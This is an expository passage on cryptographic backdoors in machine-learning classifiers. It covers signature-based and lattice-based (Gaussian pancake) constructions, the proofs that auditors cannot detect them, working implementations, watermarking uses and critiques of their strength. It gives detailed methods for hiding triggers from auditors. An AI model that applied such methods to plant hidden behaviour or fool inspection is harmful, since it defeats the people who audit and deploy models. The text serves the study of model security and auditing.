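Groups 1 and 2 have the wrong parity, and one flip corrects each. Group 3 has the right parity, but switching its last bit to "approve" makes it wrong, so a second bit in that group must also change. The total is four flips, the worst case of $n + 1$. With $n$ this small, the backdoor would not stay secret for long, because 512 of the 4,096 possible sign patterns pass the check.

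A neural network can compute all of this. A threshold unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level. With two inputs of weight 1, a level of 2 gives logical AND and a level of 1 gives OR. One input with weight $-1$ and a level of 0 gives NOT. Combinations of these three can perform any computation on bits, including the parities, the comparisons and the final switch between $N(x)$ and $x_{\text{out}}$.

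An auditor who can only query $N'$ has almost no chance of finding an input that matches the checksum, even without any cryptographic assumption. Until the first match, each answer rules out only one more candidate for $v$, so $q$ queries succeed with probability at most $q/2^n$, however the auditor chooses them. But anyone who can see inside the network can read off the groups and $v$, and then activate the backdoor on any input. Customers with enough varied activated inputs could also solve for the groups and the secret bits by Gaussian elimination, since parities are linear equations.

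### Signatures in place of the checksum

The checksum fails because the information needed to recognise a match is also enough to produce one. Digital signatures separate these two abilities.

In the full construction, the trainer generates a signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, and puts $\mathsf{vk}$ in the model. The model then treats every input as three pieces laid end to end. The first is a message $w$, which holds most of the application. The second is a single bit $y$ for the desired output, and the third is a string $\sigma$ of $n$ bits where a signature might be. If $h$ is the honest model, the backdoored one is

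$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$y = 0$ means "approve" and $y = 1$ means "deny". The backdoor key is $\mathsf{sk}$. To activate the backdoor on an application, Snoogle leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the desired decision, computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, (w, y))$ and writes it over the last $n$ bits. The original and modified applications differ in at most $n + 1$ bits, a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{n+1}$. With a 512-bit signature, that is at most 513 bits, and about half as many on average because roughly half of the old bits already match the new ones. The method also works on real-valued inputs, for instance by using the sign of each coordinate to carry one bit of the signature. In both cases, the form must have enough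 room for a signature in fields whose exact content nobody cares about.

The backdoor works with any classifier $h$, whether a neural network, a decision tree or a points-based scorecard, because the wrapper only has to run $h$ and pass on its answer. Snoogle can add the wrapper without the training data and without retraining $h$. Anyone else who handles the finished model before the bank installs it could do the same.

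### Why querying the model does not help

The proof of black-box undetectability turns a successful auditor into a forger. Suppose that an efficient auditor $A$ can tell $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ with advantage $\delta$. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so $A$ can only behave differently after submitting an input that has one:

$$\left| \Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}} = 1] \right| \le \Pr[A \text{ submits a valid signature}].$$

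A forger who has only a verification key can train an ordinary $h$, run $A$, answer all of $A$'s queries with $h$, and check each query with Verify. With probability at least $\delta$, one of the queries passes, which gives the forger a valid signature without having seen one. In a secure scheme this happens only with negligible probability, so $\delta$ is negligible.

The forger could also show $A$ the complete code of $\tilde{h}$, because the code contains only the public key. Even an auditor who has read all the code therefore can't find an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. This property is stronger than black-box undetectability, and the checksum version doesn't have it.

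Non-replicability also follows by reduction to forgery, provided the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the signing key can produce a new valid signature, even on a message that already has one. Otherwise a customer could change a few bits of a purchased signature and have a new activated application. The printed definition should also exclude purchased applications from both positions in the winning pair. It currently bars them as the altered member $\tilde{x}^*$ but not as the other member, $x^*$, so a customer could win by submitting a purchased before-and-after pair in reverse order.

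With that repair, the proof works. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}}$ be an attacker who has bought any number of activated applications and produces a winning pair. A valid signature on either member of the pair would be a forgery, so except with negligible probability neither has one. The pair must then be a natural adversarial example of $h$, and an outsider who has bought nothing can find such a pair too. The outsider replaces the verification key in $\tilde{h}$ with one they generated themselves and runs $\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}}$ on the modified model. Whenever $\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}}$ requests an activated application, the outsider signs it with their own signing key. The new key comes from the same distribution as the old one, so $\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}}$ does as well as before. The pair it produces also works on the original model because it relies on neither key.

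In the loan example, this protects Snoogle's business. The signature covers all of $w$, so a customer who corrects one digit of their income after buying the service needs a new signature from Snoogle, and a friend with a different application cannot use the old one.

### Why one-way functions are enough

These proofs need only a strongly unforgeable signature scheme, which can be built from any one-way function. Leslie Lamport's 1979 method shows the basic idea. For each bit of the message, the signer draws two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, applies the one-way function $f$ to both, and publishes the results. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit. Anyone can check the signature by applying $f$ to the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published values. A forger who wants to turn a 0 into a 1 would have to invert $f$ to get the unrevealed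 secret.

Each such key can sign only one message, but the signer can bundle many of them under one short public key with a tree of hash values (a hash is a fixed-length digest of a longer string). Snoogle could therefore serve many customers. But a signature on a 256-bit digest, made with 256-bit secrets, is 65,536 bits long before the tree adds more, while a signature from Ed25519, a common modern scheme, is only 512 bits. Assuming that one-way functions exist is enough to show that the backdoor exists, but a trainer who wanted to use it would choose a scheme with shorter signatures and accept the more specific assumption behind it.

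### What an auditor can see inside

An auditor who inspects the model's internals can see the signature verification procedure, which honest training never produces. The auditor can't activate the backdoor but can remove it by deleting the verification branch, which restores the honest classifier.

Reviewers often miss components of this kind. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of attacks that add malicious parts to a network's structure, cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-network. Automated inspection can find obvious branches, but it often fails when the attacker spreads the mechanism over several layers. An attacker can also tamper with the compiler, the program that translates a finished model into machine code. In an attack called ImpNet, the compiler inserts the trigger detector,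 so an auditor who reads the model as the trainer delivered it finds nothing. A commercial scanner has flagged backdoor-like branches in public models, but Childress and colleagues treat these only as suspicious, because nobody has publicly shown that one of them can be triggered.

A trainer can also make the verification circuit less conspicuous. Verifying a signature normally takes a long computation, which would add many layers to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by extending the signature with a transcript of its own verification, listing every intermediate value. The network then only has to check that each step follows from earlier ones. It can check all the steps at once, so the circuit's depth stays constant, though the signature is longer.

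They also describe a version that needs just four layers and uses a signature scheme based on lattices. The signature on a message $m$ is a string $\sigma$ of zeros and ones that satisfies a list of equations

$$m \cdot A_i \cdot \sigma = t_i \pmod q,$$

where the matrices $A_i$ and targets $t_i$ are part of the public key. Without the signing key it is hard to find a $\sigma$ that even comes close to all the targets. The first layer of the network multiplies every bit of $m$ by every bit of $\sigma$. The second adds up the products with the right weights, subtracts the targets, and passes each difference $z$ through $\sin(\pi z / q)$, which is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$. For $q = 8$, a difference of 16 gives 0, a difference of 17 gives about 0.38 and a difference of 20 gives 1. The third layer tests whether each value is close enough to zero, and the fourth tests whether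 all of them passed.

This circuit runs in parallel with the classifier, so a network that already has four or more layers gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think it looks more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose circuit would, but they could not prove it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Sine units would also stand out in most classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) instead hides the circuit by obfuscation and keeps the signature to make the backdoor non-replicable.

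Cryptography is also hard to build out of neurons because cryptographic procedures turn bits into bits, while neural networks turn real numbers into real numbers, according to the research abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025). Threshold units get round this by forcing every value to 0 or 1. The ReLU units in most modern networks are continuous, so a circuit made only of them can't jump from 0 to 1, and somebody could feed it values in between, which the signature scheme's security proof does not cover. A trainer can avoid the problem by running the verification as ordinary code next to the network, but an auditor will find it more easily there.

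### A working version for images

The first implementations appeared in 2025. Van Harskamp's master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), includes two signature-based backdoors. One uses RSA, which is based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the other uses Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, which is based on systems of quadratic equations. A few months later, in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers and measured its effects.

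Their design keeps the verifier and the classifier as separate blocks. To activate the backdoor, the attacker combines a text of their choice and the image's true label into a message, signs it, and hides the message and signature in the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions. Changing a pixel's least significant bit alters its brightness by one step out of 256, which is too small to see. For each incoming image, the system extracts these bits and runs the verifier on them. If the signature is valid, the system swaps the classifier's scores so that the category numbered just before the true one gets the highest score.

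The team tested this with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand).

| Accuracy of the model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored, valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

A signature shifted by one pixel had no effect. The theory predicts these results, since the classifier is the same in every row and only the override is new. The tests are more informative about how much space a signature needs, which the proofs leave out. A 512-bit Ed25519 signature fits easily into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, needs 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits, and the team could use it only on the larger ImageNet pictures.

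It was also slow, because extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel processing to reduce it. As they describe the system, it runs the extraction on every image, so ordinary use would be slower too. The formal black-box auditor sees a model's answers but not how long they take. A real client can time the model, and would have reason to look inside a small classifier that took many times longer than it should.

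The implementation is also weaker than the theory in that its signature covers only the text and the label, not the picture. The backdoor is presented as non-replicable, but someone who obtained one activated image could copy all of its least significant bits into another picture of the same size, and the verifier as described would accept it. In the bank example, this would be equivalent to a customer passing the purchased digits on to a friend. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction rules this out because its signature covers the rest of the input.

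### Using the same mechanism for protection

An owner can put a secret override in their own model for legitimate reasons, and Ngo and colleagues built three such applications.

The first is a watermark, a way to prove that a suspicious service is running a stolen copy of a model. The owner takes 100 images of handwritten digits, which have nothing to do with the model's normal task, and uses a secret key to compute an arbitrary label for each. A third-party auditor receives the images, labels and signatures. When the auditor submits an image with a valid signature, the model returns that image's arbitrary label. A model that returns all 100 labels is almost certainly a copy of the owner's.

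The second application restricts access. Users send a signing key along with each batch of images, the system uses it to sign part of the batch, and the verifier checks the result. Without the right key the system scrambles the answers. (Sending a private key to the server is a poor way to use signatures. Users could sign on their own machines and send only the signature.)

The third traces leaks by giving each customer a copy of the model with its own secret labels for the same 100 images, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

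| Use | What the figures measure | With the right key or signatures | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Secret labels returned | 100% on both datasets | 14% on CIFAR-10, 0% on ImageNet |
| Access control | Accuracy on the normal task | 92.26% on CIFAR-10, 80.11% on ImageNet | 9.91% and 0.09% |
| Leak tracing | Secret labels matched, 100 simulated customers | 100% on both datasets | 10.04% and 0.10% on average, at most 23% and 2% |

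The figures in the last column are close to chance, which is 10% with ten categories and 0.1% with a thousand. The 23% is the highest of 9,900 mismatched pairs, and chance alone would produce a maximum about that high.

All three applications require that outsiders can only query the model. Because the verifier is a separate block, the watermark survives further training of the classifier, but a thief who has the files can delete it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark also doesn't stop a thief from training a new model on the old one's answers, and they suggest limiting the number of queries or combining the watermark with access control.

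*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a proof of ownership that is harder for a thief to remove because it has no separate verifier. The trainer's secret is instead built into the random numbers of the network's first layer. The secret is an input whose output is unusually close to the network's output for the all-zero input. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on both inputs, but even someone with all the weights can't efficiently find such an input. The basic version works only once, since whoever sees the proof can repeat it. The trainer can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows the secret without revealing it. The method applies only to networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input.

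### Signatures that protect the input

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used signatures to prevent adversarial examples before anyone had used them to plant such examples. They start from any classifier $h$ with a small error rate $\alpha$ that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits. They change the task so that every genuine input $x$ comes with a signature, and the new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters $x$ would need a new signature, which no efficient attacker can produce.

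In the complete construction, each example carries a fresh verification key, because a learner in the standard setting gets only examples and no separate public key. An attacker could then substitute a key whose signing key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the original can be recovered despite a limited number of wrong bits. If the code tolerates 1,000 wrong bits, an attacker who may change at most 1,000 can't replace the key. Against efficient attackers within that limit, the classifier's error rate stays at $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still fool it by changing the same few bits of $x$ as before and finding a matching signature by exhaustive search.

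Some systems can't refuse to answer, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car. For these, Garg and colleagues give a second construction that repeats the signature many times so that an attacker can't alter every copy. Attackers with limited computing power then almost never succeed, while those with unlimited power can reduce the classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. This construction works only for a specially designed task, whereas the version that can refuse to answer can be added to any classifier.

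For a lender, the hard part would be finding someone to sign the data. An employer's payroll system could sign an income figure, and the bank could then reject any application where that figure had since changed. This would stop Snoogle's customers from using signed fields to trigger the backdoor, but only if the bank ran the check itself, outside the model that Snoogle supplied. The check would not catch a figure that was false when the employer signed it, or changes to fields that applicants fill in themselves.

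Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoor can be seen as another example of the gap that Garg and colleagues studied between efficient attackers and those with unlimited computing power. If the honest model is robust, only someone with the key or unlimited computing power can find the backdoored version's adversarial examples. Garg and colleagues also proved that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on inputs that can be generated efficiently, some problems in NP must be hard on average.

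## Backdoors in random Fourier feature models

In the white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for random Fourier features, the trainer runs the client's chosen algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws at the start. The code therefore lacks the verification branch that an auditor could find and delete in a signature-based backdoor.

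### A classifier with a random first layer

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features (RFF) in 2007 as a cheap substitute for the Gaussian kernel, a method that compares each new case with all the old ones and gives more weight to those nearby. Comparing everything with everything gets slow on large datasets. RFF avoids this as follows:

1. For each of $m$ features, draw a frequency vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a phase $b_i$ between 0 and 1.
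2. Turn each input $x$ into the $m$ numbers $\phi_i(x) = \cos(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i))$, where the inner product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.
3. Train a linear classifier on these numbers, which means finding one weight $w_i$ for each feature.

The finished model is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

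Only the weights $w_i$ depend on the training data. The method works because inputs that are close together get similar features. If two inputs are a distance $r$ apart, the correlation between their features, averaged over the random draw, is $e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}$, which is the Gaussian kernel. To approximate the kernel to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, the trainer needs on the order of $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(d/\varepsilon\delta)$ features.

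An honest first layer is therefore a table of Gaussian noise, and noise is what an auditor expects to find there.

### Gaussian pancakes

The dishonest trainer draws the frequency vectors from a distribution that looks like Gaussian noise but has a pattern along one secret direction. The pattern comes from continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem Bruna, Regev and colleagues defined in *Continuous LWE* (2020). CLWE is a real-number version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations over the integers modulo $q$.

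Fix a secret vector $s$ of length 1. Each CLWE sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ and the number

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part, and $e$ is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\beta$. As $y$ moves along the secret direction, $z$ cycles from 0 to 1 over and over, and $\gamma$ sets how fast. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a uniformly random number unrelated to $y$.

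Now keep only the samples whose $z$ is very close to ½, and throw the $z$ away. The vectors that remain lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to $s$, about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick. In all other directions they are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". (Bruna and colleagues keep the samples with $z$ near 0. Goldwasser and colleagues moved the layers by half a step, because the backdoor needs them there.)

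For $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$, the layers are 0.16 apart, so about 25 fit between $-2$ and $2$, where most of a bell curve lies. With $\beta = 0.01$, each layer is 0.0016 thick.

The backdoor key is the vector $k = \gamma s$. By construction, $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or $-1.5$, for every frequency vector $g_i$.

### Why the decision flips

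To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds $k$ to the input. Take one feature, write $\theta$ for its angle $2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)$, and let $\langle g, k\rangle = N + \tfrac12 + e$, with $N$ a whole number and $e$ a small error. Then

$$\cos(\theta + 2\pi\langle g, k\rangle) = \cos(\theta + 2\pi N + \pi + 2\pi e) = -\cos(\theta + 2\pi e) \approx -\cos\theta.$$

The $N$ full turns leave the feature unchanged, and the extra half-turn reverses its sign. For example, a feature whose angle was a tenth of a turn goes from 0.81 to $-0.81$ if $\langle g, k\rangle = 3.5$, and to $-0.88$ if $\langle g, k\rangle = 3.48$. The number of full turns varies between features, but every angle ends up half a turn from where it started, so the weighted sum changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval.

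This argument works for any weights, so the trainer doesn't have to know them in advance. A client who trained the last layer in-house, using frequency vectors from Snoogle, would still get a backdoored model. But the argument assumes that the score has no constant term, and many linear classifiers add one, for instance because approvals outnumber refusals. The constant doesn't change sign when the features do, so the decision would not flip for inputs whose weighted sum is smaller in magnitude than the constant.

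The small errors add up, but if the weight vector has length 1 and each error is at most $\tau$, the new score differs from the exact negative of the old one by at most $2\pi\sqrt{m}\,\tau$. An input's classification is certain to flip if its old score is further from zero than this bound. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that every valid input has a score of at least $m^{-a}$ in absolute value, for some constant $a$. They then set $\tau = d^{-b}$ and choose the exponent $b$ (unrelated to the phases $b_i$) large enough to keep the error below this margin.

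The assumption cannot hold for every possible input if the model approves some and refuses others, because the score varies continuously with $x$ and must be exactly zero somewhere in between. It can hold on a restricted set, such as forms whose fields take rounded values. Where it fails, the theorem still covers the inputs that do have a margin. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the usual methods for finding adversarial examples to flip the borderline inputs, which are easy to flip anyway.

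### A key that touches few coordinates

As described so far, the key changes every coordinate of the input. To change fewer, the trainer can pick $d$ of the input's $D$ coordinates at random, draw the pancakes and the key in those $d$ dimensions, and fill the rest of each frequency vector with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is zero outside the chosen positions, so the inner products stay close to half-integers.

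For any constant $c$, the trainer can take $d = D^{1/c}$. The key then changes $D^{1/c}$ coordinates and has length $2D^{1/(2c)}$. With $D = 10{,}000$ and $c = 4$, the key changes ten coordinates and has length about 6.3.

This doesn't weaken the theorem, because $d$ still grows as a power of $D$. At any fixed size, however, it reduces security, because an auditor who guesses the positions faces a problem in only $d$ dimensions, and ten is tiny by cryptographic standards. A trainer who wanted 500 dimensions, a more typical size for lattice cryptography, would need a key that changes 500 coordinates and has a length of about 45.

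### Why spectral tests see nothing

The spectral detector of 2018 looks for a direction in which the data vary unusually. Pancakes cut a bell curve into slices, and if the slices are close together the variance hardly changes. It follows from Bruna and colleagues' calculation, converted to Gaussians of variance 1, that the variance along the secret direction exceeds 1 by about

$$8\pi^2\gamma^2 e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}.$$

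For $\gamma = 6.3$ this is around $10^{-339}$. An auditor would need well over $10^{600}$ frequency vectors to measure a difference this small, and a model of this kind has perhaps a thousand.

The test is practical when the layers are far apart, meaning $\gamma$ is small, because Bruna and colleagues show that it needs a number of samples exponential in $\gamma^2$. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that fitting polynomials of degree about $\gamma^2$ also solves CLWE when the noise is small. It conjectures that this running time is close to the best possible, which would leave little room to improve on the test.

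Bruna and colleagues also proved a limit on statistical-query algorithms without relying on any unproved assumption. These algorithms get information about a distribution only through approximate averages of chosen functions. When $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$ or more, they need exponentially many queries to find the pancakes, even if the averages are exponentially precise. This result covers a large family of detectors, but not those that use the exact values of individual samples.

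If the trainer left out the noise ($\beta = 0$), an auditor could recover the secret $s$ with the LLL algorithm, which finds short lattice vectors. LLL finds whole-number multiples of the samples that add up to a vector $v$ so short that $\gamma\langle v, s\rangle$ lies between $-½$ and $½$. "Mod 1" then has no effect, which leaves an ordinary linear equation for $s$. With $d$ such equations, the auditor can solve for $s$. Noise defeats this attack because the multiples are huge and magnify the errors. The trainer wants enough noise to defeat LLL, but little enough that decisions flip reliably. The theorem permits any $\beta$ that shrinks no faster than a power of $1/d$.

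### From an auditor to a lattice algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues use a reduction to cover every efficient detector. Suppose an auditor could efficiently tell backdoored RFF models from clean ones. Someone given a set of vectors, either all Gaussian or all pancakes, could use them as frequency vectors, complete the honest training, and show the model to the auditor. They could then tell from the auditor's answer which kind of vectors they had.

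Any method that can distinguish Gaussian pancakes from ordinary Gaussian samples can also solve CLWE, the problem of deciding whether $z$ depends on $y$ in a set of pairs $(y, z)$. The solver keeps only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is near ½. These vectors are ordinary Gaussian samples if $z$ is unrelated to $y$, and Gaussian pancakes otherwise.

The last step, from CLWE to lattices, is Bruna and colleagues' main theorem. Every lattice has a dual, the set of points whose inner product with each lattice point is a whole number. To find the dual point $u$ closest to a target $t = u + v$, the reduction draws random lattice points $y$ and computes $\langle y, t\rangle$. Because $\langle y, u\rangle$ is whole, the fractional part of the result depends only on the offset $v$. With some noise added to smooth out the gaps between lattice points, each $y$ and its fractional part become a CLWE sample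 whose secret direction is that of $v$. An algorithm for CLWE would therefore reveal $v$, and so $u$.

A quantum procedure then uses this ability to produce shorter random lattice points, and the two steps alternate until the points are short enough to solve GapSVP and SIVP, the lattice problems behind the theorem. The quantum step loses a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ each time, and $\gamma$ has to make up for the loss. This is where the requirement $\gamma \ge 2\sqrt{d}$ comes from. (Bruna and colleagues use Gaussians of variance $1/2\pi$, so in the units used here $0.8\sqrt{d}$ would be enough.)

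*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a simpler reduction that doesn't need a quantum computer. It adds a little Gaussian noise to ordinary LWE samples so that the whole numbers become continuous. It then rescales each coordinate to be uniform between 0 and 1, and replaces it with a Gaussian number that has the same fractional part. A final rescaling and a random rotation turn the result into a CLWE sample. An auditor who could detect the backdoor with an ordinary computer could therefore also solve LWE with one.

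Their reduction also works for sparse secrets, which they point out shrinks the change an undetectable backdoor needs. If LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve, $\gamma$ can be as small as just above $\sqrt{\log D}$. This assumption is stronger than the one in the 2022 backdoor theorem, though *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes a version of it as widely used and consistent with the best known algorithms. The key can't get much shorter, because below $\sqrt{\log D}$ an exponential in $\gamma^2$ is no more than a power of $D$, and the variance test becomes efficient.

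### An implementation in ordinary Python

For four years this backdoor existed only as a proof. In September 2026 Michael Collins and five colleagues, most of them at Old Dominion University, published *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They found that planting the backdoor doesn't take special cryptographic software. They used NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work, and released the code.

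Sampling vectors from the pancake distribution was the hard part. Their first method follows the definition directly. It draws a Gaussian vector, computes $z$, and keeps the vector only if $z$ is within $\tau$ of ½. At $\tau = 0.1$ this discards about four vectors in five, and at smaller values it becomes impractical. For the larger keys at high precision, 1,200 frequency vectors would take between ten million and a hundred million attempts. Their second method discards no vectors. It picks a layer at random, with the probability given by the bell curve, then picks a position inside the layer and fills in the other directions with Gaussian numbers.

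In the main test, inputs had 64 coordinates, the key changed ten of them, and the model had 1,200 features and was trained on 6,000 examples. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, and a clean model on 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of decisions, compared with 48.9% for a random "fake key".

The theorem promises that practically every decision flips, so 86.9% was too low. The team traced the shortfall to the exponent $b$. Their program chose the smallest value that kept the inner products near half-integers, which was $b = 1$, and this left errors of up to 0.1 in each. With $b = 3$ the errors shrink to 0.001 and the problem disappears:

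| $b$ | Method for drawing the pancakes | Flipped by the key | Flipped by a fake key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discarding | 0.828 | 0.490 |
| 3 | Discarding | 0.998 | 0.488 |
| 3 | Direct | 0.999 | 0.500 |

(The first row is a repeat of the main test, with a slightly lower result.)

The error bound, which without its constant is $\sqrt{m}\,d^{-b}$, explains only part of the variation in flip rates that Collins and colleagues attribute to it. Doubling the number of features from 1,200 to 2,400 makes the bound worse, yet it raised the flip rate at $b = 1$ from 84.3% to 96.3%. The bound is calculated as if all errors pushed the score in the same direction, but they are random and partly cancel, more so when there are many features.

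The team then looked for differences between the backdoored model and a clean one. They ran three tests on the frequency vectors: two checked whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and one counted eigenvalues outside the range expected of a random matrix. Three more tests compared the models' distribution of scores, share of positive decisions and spread of confidence on ordinary inputs. None of the six showed a significant difference. The lowest p-value was 0.081, and no eigenvalues fell outside the expected range. The team repeated one test of each kind on nine other combinations of sizes, with up to 128 coordinates and up to 40 of them in the key, and again found no significant difference.

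These tests are a good check for programming mistakes, but their results were almost certain in advance. The excess variance that the eigenvalue test is meant to detect is about $10^{-339}$ at these settings, regardless of how hard CLWE is. The team also ran the tests on two clean models to check that the tests were sensitive enough to find a difference. But two clean models come from the same distribution, so this comparison only measures how often the tests raise false alarms. To measure sensitivity, the team would have needed a backdoor designed to be detectable, such as one with widely spaced layers.

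They also expected detection to get easier as the key covers a larger share of the coordinates, and were reassured to see no such trend. The theory suggests that detection should instead get harder, because a key with more non-zero coordinates has to be searched for in more dimensions. The sparsest keys are therefore the weakest. With 64 coordinates and five in the key, there are about 7.6 million possible sets of positions, few enough for an auditor to try them all and search for the secret direction in five dimensions for each one.

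Collins and colleagues chose their sizes for convenience and say that these provide no evidence about cryptographic hardness. They showed that the mechanism works as described and that a competent programmer can build it. It is still unknown whether a version large enough to be secure would be practical.

### How much the key is worth

This backdoor is replicable, because subtracting an original file from its altered version gives the key. A leaked pair would also expose the trainer, because an auditor with a candidate key can compute its inner product with each frequency vector. In an honestly trained model, about 20% of the results fall within 0.1 of a half-integer. In Collins and colleagues' models, 96% did with the discarding method and all of them did with the direct one, which would not happen in an honest draw of 1,200 vectors. Collins and colleagues also note a risk to the key holder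 that a client who keeps its logs might notice the same difference between the files in many unrelated pairs. A refused applicant who applies again with an altered file gives the bank both files needed to compute the key.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, raises the more basic objection that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. In the paper's terms, the backdoor's "strength", a ratio between what outsiders and the key holder can achieve, is less than one.

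The kernel formula shows how this can happen. Shift an input by any vector $\Delta$ chosen without knowledge of the key. The expected correlation between the old features and the new ones is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

| Length of the shift | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 |
| 6.3 (the key in the main test) | about $10^{-343}$ |

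After a shift of 0.5, the features are almost unrelated to the original ones and the decision is close to a coin toss, which is why fake keys flipped between 48.8% and 50% of decisions. An outsider who can run the model can try random shifts of length 0.5 until one flips the decision. This takes two attempts on average, and the chance that ten all fail is about one in a thousand. The resulting change is about twelve times shorter than the key and can be confined to one coordinate, while the key needs ten.

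Goldwasser and colleagues claimed the opposite, that their backdoor needs a change of only $d^{\varepsilon}$, far smaller than the $\sqrt{d}$ needed for a natural adversarial example. The $\sqrt{d}$ figure comes from geometric results showing that a random point in $d$ dimensions is very likely to lie within about $\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. This is only an upper limit, and in an RFF model the boundary is much nearer. An outsider can cross it with a shift of roughly constant length regardless of $d$, whereas the key gets longer as $d$ grows.

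Changing the scale of the frequency vectors doesn't make the claim true. If the trainer draws smaller vectors, random shifts have to be longer to scramble the features, but the key also has to be longer by the same factor.

A shorter key doesn't help the trainer either, because the expression $e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}$ determines both how visible the pancakes are to a variance test and how correlated the features remain after a random shift of the same length as the key. Take 1,200 frequency vectors in 64 dimensions. A key of length 0.4 would raise the variance along its direction by more than half, and an eigenvalue test would catch it. At length 0.5 the increase is only 14%, which is lost in the sampling noise, but a random shift of that length also scrambles the features, so disrupting them no longer requires the key.

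The key holder can flip practically every decision on the first attempt, without access to the model. They need to know only that the applicant would be refused, since the same change turns an approval into a refusal. Someone without the key who can only submit loan applications has an even chance of success with each, and repeated attempts might attract attention. The key holder's advantage is modest and mostly disappears once outsiders have a copy of the model and can test their shifts in private.

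The change is also larger than "slight" suggests. A model of this kind treats two applicants as unrelated even at a distance of 0.5 on the kernel's scale, so it can learn only from closer cases. A client who wants useful predictions therefore has to scale the data so that similar applicants are less than 0.5 apart. A shift of 6.3 then moves an applicant far from everyone in the training data, which a simple check for implausible values could detect.

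The objection also weakens the argument, based on this construction, that no test could separate a robust model from a backdoored one that looks the same. Honest RFF models are not robust to input changes as large as the key, even if the trainer uses a robust method for the last layer, because the random first layer has already scrambled the input. A robustness certifier would therefore be correct to reject both the honest and the backdoored model.

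None of this affects the proof of undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a pattern in a model's random numbers that nobody can find by reading the weights, and that the client must certify the randomness as well as check the training data and the algorithm. But RFF models are a poor place to use such a backdoor, because they are so fragile at that scale that an attacker hardly needs a key.

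## Backdoors hidden in sparse weight directions

Most networks in use today are built from ReLU units rather than cosines. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor in a small ReLU network by giving its random weights slightly more variance along one secret direction. In May 2026 two research groups adapted the idea to trained image classifiers.

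### A threshold on random ReLUs

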